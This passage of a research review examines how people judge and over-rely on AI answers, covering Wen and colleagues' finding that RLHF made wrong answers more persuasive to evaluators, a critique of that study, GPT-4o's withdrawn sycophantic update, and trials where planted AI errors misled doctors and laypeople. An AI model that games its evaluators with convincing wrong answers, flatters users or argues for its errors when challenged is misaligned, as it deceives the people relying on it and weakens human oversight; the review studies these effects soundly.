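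Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question was cut down to two options, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote for a programming problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The language models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

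For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. Each row below compares evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF.

| Task and training signal | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
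|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall accuracy fell below chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline.

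The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory or relied on invented, irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics were plausible. Faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs passed those tests but failed the benchmark's more thorough ones.

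Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to guess persuasively. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to read everything. The original paper doesn't mention the missing information.

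Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the missing-information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than guessing. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, so the newer model or the prompt also made a difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the other two signals. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

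This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least to the extent that Wen and colleagues reported. It weakens the finding about people much less, because that finding doesn't depend on how the models came to write persuasively. The evaluators had the passage in front of them, and they approved many more wrong answers once training had made those answers persuasive.

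### Optimising for votes and thumbs-up

Companies have tuned models to please users. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then changed its rules and added the public version.

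The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The results of its usual tests were good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested people liked the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

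That trial should not have been very reassuring, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies, which took their side, rated them as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A thumbs-up for such a reply measures the user's satisfaction rather than the quality of the advice.

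### What raters can look up and what they stand to lose

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants $5 or $8, about $12 an hour, and told those judging trivia answers not to look them up. That instruction makes sense because the study was about how people read explanations, not how well they search. But a saver deciding where to put £25,000 can check an answer online and has a reason to. These experiments therefore measured overconfidence in first impressions.

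Arena voters can look things up, and their prompts may come from real needs, but they often vote before they have used the answer. Someone who asks for a travel plan can vote for it months before the trip. Voting is also optional, so the results come only from people who chose to use the site and to vote. In the French data, researchers also can't account for people who voted many times.

Wen and colleagues tested conditions closer to real checking, because evaluators had the source material or could run the program, and earned more for correct verdicts. But the evaluators had only minutes and little at stake. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, and no one had to rely on the answer afterwards.

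## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Some experiments give people problems to solve instead of asking for ratings. The researchers offer participants an AI's help and choose the questions on which that help is wrong. Other participants work without AI, which shows how often people would have been right on their own and therefore how much the wrong advice lowered their accuracy.

Researchers can produce the wrong advice by secretly instructing a chatbot to get certain questions wrong, replaying mistakes that a model made earlier, or writing the mistakes themselves. Some first build trust with correct advice. In a mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the supposed AI was right on the first ten cases and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

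### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

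Participants could consult GPT-4o, a now outdated model, in a chat window. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

In the first experiment, people without the chat got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it would give the correct answer and 31.5% when it would give a wrong one. These percentages include the many questions on which participants never opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it would give a wrong answer. If the chat made no difference when people didn't open it, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they did (the 14.3-point drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, divided by 0.528).

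Having the chat also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Those who happened to get more questions with wrong advice were not noticeably less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. But the experiments recorded people's answers without measuring how much they thought. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach unaided, so someone who worked through the problem, made the common mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would still count as having surrendered.

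The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chat at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chat was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. So people who got correct advice were still much more accurate under the time limit than people who had no AI and no limit. People followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

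In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table compares their accuracy with that of the other groups.

| | Without AI | Right answer on offer | Wrong answer on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
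| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When they opened the chat, participants with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants with neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. But they did much better without AI too, and wrong advice still put them about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the other group. That comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without AI. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, since the same people got both.

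### Why press reports say both 73% and 80%

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, wrote that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Ars Technica's report, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, put the figure at 73.2%. In the paper, the 80% figure (79.8% before rounding) comes from the first experiment alone. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments, including the group with incentives and feedback, which accepted wrong answers 57.9% of the time.

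Both percentages count only the questions on which the chat was wrong and the participant had opened it. In the first experiment, participants gave the chat's wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where the chat was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). These figures are shares of questions, not the share of people who surrendered. They also don't measure how many wrong answers the AI caused, because many participants would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

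People overruled the faulty AI 26.8% of the time. In 19.7% of cases, they rejected its answer and got the question right, and in another 7.1%, they rejected it but were still wrong. Ars Technica also reported that people overruled the AI only 19.7% of the time, which leaves out the second group.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of these wrong, probably because few people write about such details online. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most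 of them right, but all those tested failed on the hardest question.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. The AI sometimes failed to reply, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. There, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI's answers and 3% with them. "Declining" includes blank answers and random typing as well as "I don't know".

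The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth experiment repeated this rule beside every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like AI summaries in a search engine.

| | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
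|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third experiment, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth experiment, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth experiment, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

With no money at stake, people answered more questions with the AI than without it, but got only about a third as many right. Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must therefore have led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. When people could choose whether to use the AI, they asked for its advice on about five of the six questions.

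Only the third experiment measured confidence. With AI, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was. Some of that rise comes from fewer people declining to answer, since those who decline presumably report little confidence. But even if every refusal in the unpaid group without AI had scored zero, confidence in the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

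Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. If the fourth experiment's percentages are shares of all six questions, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Paying people with AI for accuracy led them to ask for advice less often and give more correct answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined, but found no clear sign that it did.

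Some participants may have looked up the answers, and the researchers did not record whether they did. If looking up answers were the main reason for the improvement, money should also have helped people without AI. It helped them in the third experiment but not in the fourth or fifth, which suggests that much of the gain came from ignoring the AI.

### What over-reliant users do

Final answers show that someone accepted an error but not how it happened. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses as they worked with a version of GPT-4 seeded with misinformation. The participants, recruited from two universities, did three kinds of task:

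- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word science article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 planted errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 pieces of false information to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues scored over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the final work. For the survival task, they compared people's rankings with and without the chatbot. They then cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, had software group similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups associated with high or low scores. They identified five behaviours:

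- **Copying and pasting.** When planning the trip, people with high over-reliance pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit them. People with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading the task first.** In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low over-reliance began by scrolling through the instructions or article before turning to the chatbot.
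- **Returning to the chatbot.** In the survival task, people with high over-reliance went back to it for each item. People with low over-reliance read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Rough or fine editing.** In the summary task, people with high over-reliance moved large blocks of text, while people with low over-reliance changed particular words and sentences.
- **Hesitating, then asking the chatbot.** Nine people with high over-reliance in the survival task paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer. One participant who had disagreed with it wrote that "it convinced me".

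The last behaviour is the most interesting, because these users had noticed that something might be wrong. One objected that there is no air on the moon. But they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had given the wrong answer, and it had instructions to defend its answers. A chatbot without such instructions might have backed down, as ChatGPT did when Jenkin demanded a source.

These behaviours are only correlated with missing errors, and each correlation appeared in only one or two of the tasks. The scoring explains part of the link with copying, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph of planted errors will have more errors in the final work. The 15-minute limit may also have led people who would normally check more carefully to copy instead. The behaviours suggest that someone may be missing errors, but they don't prove poor judgment.

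Experts can also notice errors without acting on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They flagged 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

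A person can suspect an answer, check it and still use it, so studies need to measure each step separately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. By its classification, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Most of these studies therefore can't distinguish a user who never doubted a wrong answer from one who doubted it and used it anyway.

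### Is it rational to follow the AI anyway?

A high rate of following wrong answers is not a mistake in itself, because it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right. Suppose someone is right 46% of the time alone and has a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. If they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, their best policy is to copy all of them. They will then accept every wrong answer and still be right 95% of the time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

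Marcoccia and colleagues found a fall in "I don't know" answers, but this doesn't show that people were being unreasonable. The researchers argue that their design rules out sensible deference because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, because they got no feedback and the researchers never told them which model they were using. Someone who doesn't know a turtle's colour has good reason to say "I don't know", but less reason once a trusted source has supplied an answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the fall would be as large with an AI that is usually right.

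The unnaturally high error rate also affects how much the chat helps. Even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where about half the advice was wrong, people with the chat averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chat would raise average accuracy whenever more than about 36% of its advice was right. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, good advice would add about 24 correct answers per 100 questions, and bad advice would remove fewer than one.

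People might check less if errors were that rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter with the help of boxes drawn by a simulated AI. As the boxes became more accurate, people were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. But this wouldn't reverse the result for Shaw and Nave's questions, because even if people got every question with bad advice wrong, they would still average 67% with a 95%-accurate chatbot. So these experiments are a poor argument against using an accurate AI for such questions.

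However, participants with incentives and feedback did not gain on average from an AI that was wrong half the time. They were right 64.2% of the time alone and 63.3% with the chat. The better people are at a task, the more reliable an AI has to be before deferring to it helps.

Shaw and Nave varied the advice at random, so they could tell that wrong advice caused accuracy to fall below what people managed alone. If the AI were wrong less often, these losses would be less common, but each one would be no smaller.

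People who can't tell good advice from bad should follow both equally often, and incentives shouldn't make them more selective. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones. With incentives and feedback, the figures were 92.2% and 57.7%. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people using an older kind of automated aid followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. So people can detect some bad advice, but without incentives they didn't use all of that ability. With nothing to lose, they may have reasonably decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

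In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who were told that an AI was wrong 20% of the time accepted less of its bad advice than those who were told that it was right 80% of the time.

Users' confidence is also a problem, whether or not their deference is rational. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after each question, and the ratings were about the same whether the chat would give the right answer or the wrong one. Most people could have checked these answers with a little arithmetic, but anyone who checks only when unsure would have had little warning when the AI was wrong.

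## Trials that compare people with and without subject knowledge

Shaw and Nave's questions needed only a little arithmetic, but checking a diagnosis or a business plan takes more than that. Experience seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes in this kind of work, though in several trials professionals still missed more than half of them. Few trials gave experts and laypeople the same task, so part of the comparison relies on separate studies that used different questions and models.

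People who know a subject can ask a better question, because they know which facts the AI needs. They may also notice an error in the answer or know what the answer should have been. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a patient with the worst headache of their life might doubt advice to lie down in a dark room but have no idea what else could be causing the pain.

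The knowledge also has to be about the subject being judged. The 12 experts in the *EduPanel* study had teaching experience, and they rated videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The narrator of a video on meiosis wrongly said that DNA replicates in prophase I rather than earlier, in interphase. The AI system caught the mistake, but before seeing its comments, all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one reported lacking the knowledge to judge it.

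The same experts did better on the planted errors, which the researchers chose so that anyone could verify them from the video alone. Their AUC was 0.77, compared with about 0.6 for the mostly non-specialist participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. But the tasks were very different, and every planted score was off by at least two points on a five-point scale.

### Experience and the catch rate

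The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which a simulated AI earned radiologists' trust and then gave them some wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the 27 radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
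| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a test with a flawless AI would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread over half of them.

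People with less experience also have more to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. The improvement among expert specialists was too small to rule out chance, probably because they were already doing well.

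Experts can also be too reluctant to accept correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested an image-recognition aid, not a language model, for diagnosing a condition of the oesophagus. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Non-experts were more likely than experts to use a correct suggestion to fix a wrong first answer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

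*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), one of the few studies to include both doctors and laypeople, asked five physicians and ten laypeople only to rate replies to patients' questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least likely to cause harm, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated them more complete and accurate. With so few raters, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that laypeople judge medical answers mostly by how the answers read.

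### When professional training is no help

Doctors might catch errors because they know medicine or because their training makes them more sceptical in general. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, separated these explanations by inventing a disease, so that medical knowledge couldn't help. Doctors recruited online saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

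| | Patients labelled "highly sensitive" | Patients labelled "lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

An earlier experiment with anonymous internet users had found the same pattern. When the drug worked, the doctors treated so many of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients that only about three went untreated, too few for a useful comparison. But when the drug was useless, they had enough evidence to see that. Of the patients labelled "lowly sensitive", the average doctor treated about 11, of whom about eight recovered, and left about 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered.

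Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had already tested the AI. This is a good defence of the treatment decisions but a weaker one of the ratings, which asked what the drug had done. The experiment suggests that doctors resist bad advice largely because of what they know about the case, and that this resistance may disappear when they use AI outside their field.

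### Errors that doctors let through

Experts don't always use the relevant knowledge they have. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

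Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, although its symptoms are standard medical knowledge. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. At least a fifth must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in, so editing a draft doesn't prove that the physician checked it. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

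The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the physicians would have made writing the replies themselves. It was also a simulation, so a missed error couldn't harm a patient. But real inboxes are busier, and real drafts may contain fewer serious errors than four in 18, both of which would tend to lower the catch rate.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that measured how much doctors' performance drops when AI advice is wrong. From June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

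Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors with the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, doctors with the flawed set got the first-choice diagnosis right in only about 62% of the three cases with errors.

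Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The drop among those who read the bad advice may therefore have been larger than the average drop. Every participant had access to AI and the same AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or how the doctors would have done without AI.

The problem persisted with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so the other doctors had evidently missed errors they could have corrected.

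The form of the AI's advice also affects how often people follow it when it is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* measured how often physicians followed wrong AI diagnoses in radiology cases. They did so 25% to 31% of the time with the AI's standard output, but adopted its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time when it listed several possible diagnoses.

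### What a citation does to an expert's judgment

Experts don't necessarily use citations to check an AI system's answers, even though citations are meant to make checking easier. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tried an AI system that answered questions about the scholarly literature in their own fields. Only one set out to check whether its citations were correct, and the others found wrong ones only by accident.

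The August 2026 dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge whether each of up to five passages from textbooks or guidelines supported an answer from CORA, an AI system, before they settled on a final answer. The 46 participants came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after their residency. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

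Behind the overall rise in accuracy, from 70.8% to 82.6%, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The RAIR and RSR of about 64% conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
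| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When advice came without a supporting citation, physicians were very good at resisting wrong advice but ignored most of the right advice. When it came with a citation, they accepted most of the right advice but gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians weren't reliably distinguishing passages that contained the fact needed to settle the question from passages that only dealt with the right disease and drug.

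It was still reasonable for physicians to consider citations. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. In the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where the citations seemed to support its answer and in 50 of the 75 where they didn't. Physicians' final answers were right in 101 of the 144 and 40 of the 75, so on these questions they would have done better to side with CORA even when its citations didn't seem to support its answer.

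The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't assign supporting citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer could have made physicians both see support in the passages and change their minds, even if the citation had little effect. In everyday use, when nobody asks physicians to rate each passage, they may read citations less carefully or not at all.

The researchers supplied the questions, so the study didn't test whether doctors ask better ones. When CORA was wrong, no physician who had also started out wrong reached the right answer, which shows how much correcting CORA depended on already knowing the answer. Any who doubted CORA in those cases had no better answer to give.

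### Where the public loses the right answer

Members of the public lack most of this knowledge, and they also have to decide what to tell the AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK read scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now outdated. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service site.

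When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named at least one relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the course of action about as well as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

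The conversations show where the right answer got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, about 26 percentage points on average, happened before the participant had anything to judge. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. Doctors question patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and these models asked too few questions.

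The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces GPT-4o's replies to two people given the same scenario, a brain bleed. One wrote that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other sent a very similar message, and GPT-4o suggested that they had a migraine and should rest in a dark room and take painkillers. A doctor would have known to mention or ask about a sudden onset.

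The second loss was larger. Relevant conditions came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and shorter lists were less likely to include one. But participants also showed poor judgment in choosing among the suggestions. One followed the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

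Another participant, who had no medical training, was less trusting. They held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, so tests that use a model to imitate users can make a system look easier to use than it is. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would reduce errors caused by incomplete descriptions, but users would still have to choose among the suggestions.

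Doctors can fail to benefit from a capable model too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that tested 50 doctors on diagnostic cases. Their median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors know what to ask and can follow the reply, so a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain the public's difficulties.

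### Business advice

In business, too, people who already do well may be better at choosing among an AI's suggestions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without it. They found no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

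The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out, much like the second loss in Bean and colleagues' trial. Past success is only a rough measure of knowledge, though, because it also reflects money, location and luck.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, shows that capable people can do worse with AI than without it. The researchers tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4 and designed one task to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the figures alone pointed to the wrong conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues include the experiment in their review of how people rely on AI.

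About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Most consultants therefore had the skill to solve it, but using GPT-4 led some to the wrong answer. When some challenged its analysis, GPT-4 often gave arguments for its conclusion instead of correcting it. Current models could probably solve the case easily, so the experiment is now mainly a warning about tasks that are slightly too hard for whatever model people are using.

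### Whether using AI erodes the knowledge

If catching errors depends on knowledge, AI could make its own errors harder to catch by leaving people with less practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, January 2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software developers. They had to complete coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

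Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need most for reviewing AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Asking the assistant to explain things seemed to help, since developers who did so scored better than those who simply had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

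This trial measured what people failed to learn in a single session. A study from the MIT Media Lab comes closer to measuring whether people lose skills they already have. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that, over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were genuine, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study.

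That is a large drop for one month, but a sample of 67 people is too small to estimate its size precisely. The researchers had only about 50 validated news items, so a slightly harder set in the last week could explain some of the drop, and participants may also have grown bored. All the participants came from the United States or Britain. The researchers classed a fifth of them as having drifted from judging the news themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. Chatbots that asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer slowed people down at first but led to better independent judgment later. About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fake news, even as their performance declined.

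## Tests that change the wording of a prompt

In Bean and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o gave opposite advice in reply to two similar messages about a brain bleed. The wording may have caused the difference, but a chatbot can also give different answers to the same message, so two conversations aren't enough to tell. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers keep the model and the questions fixed, vary the prompt, run each version many times and have software mark the answers. These tests measure how often a prompt leads to an error, but not whether a user would notice it.

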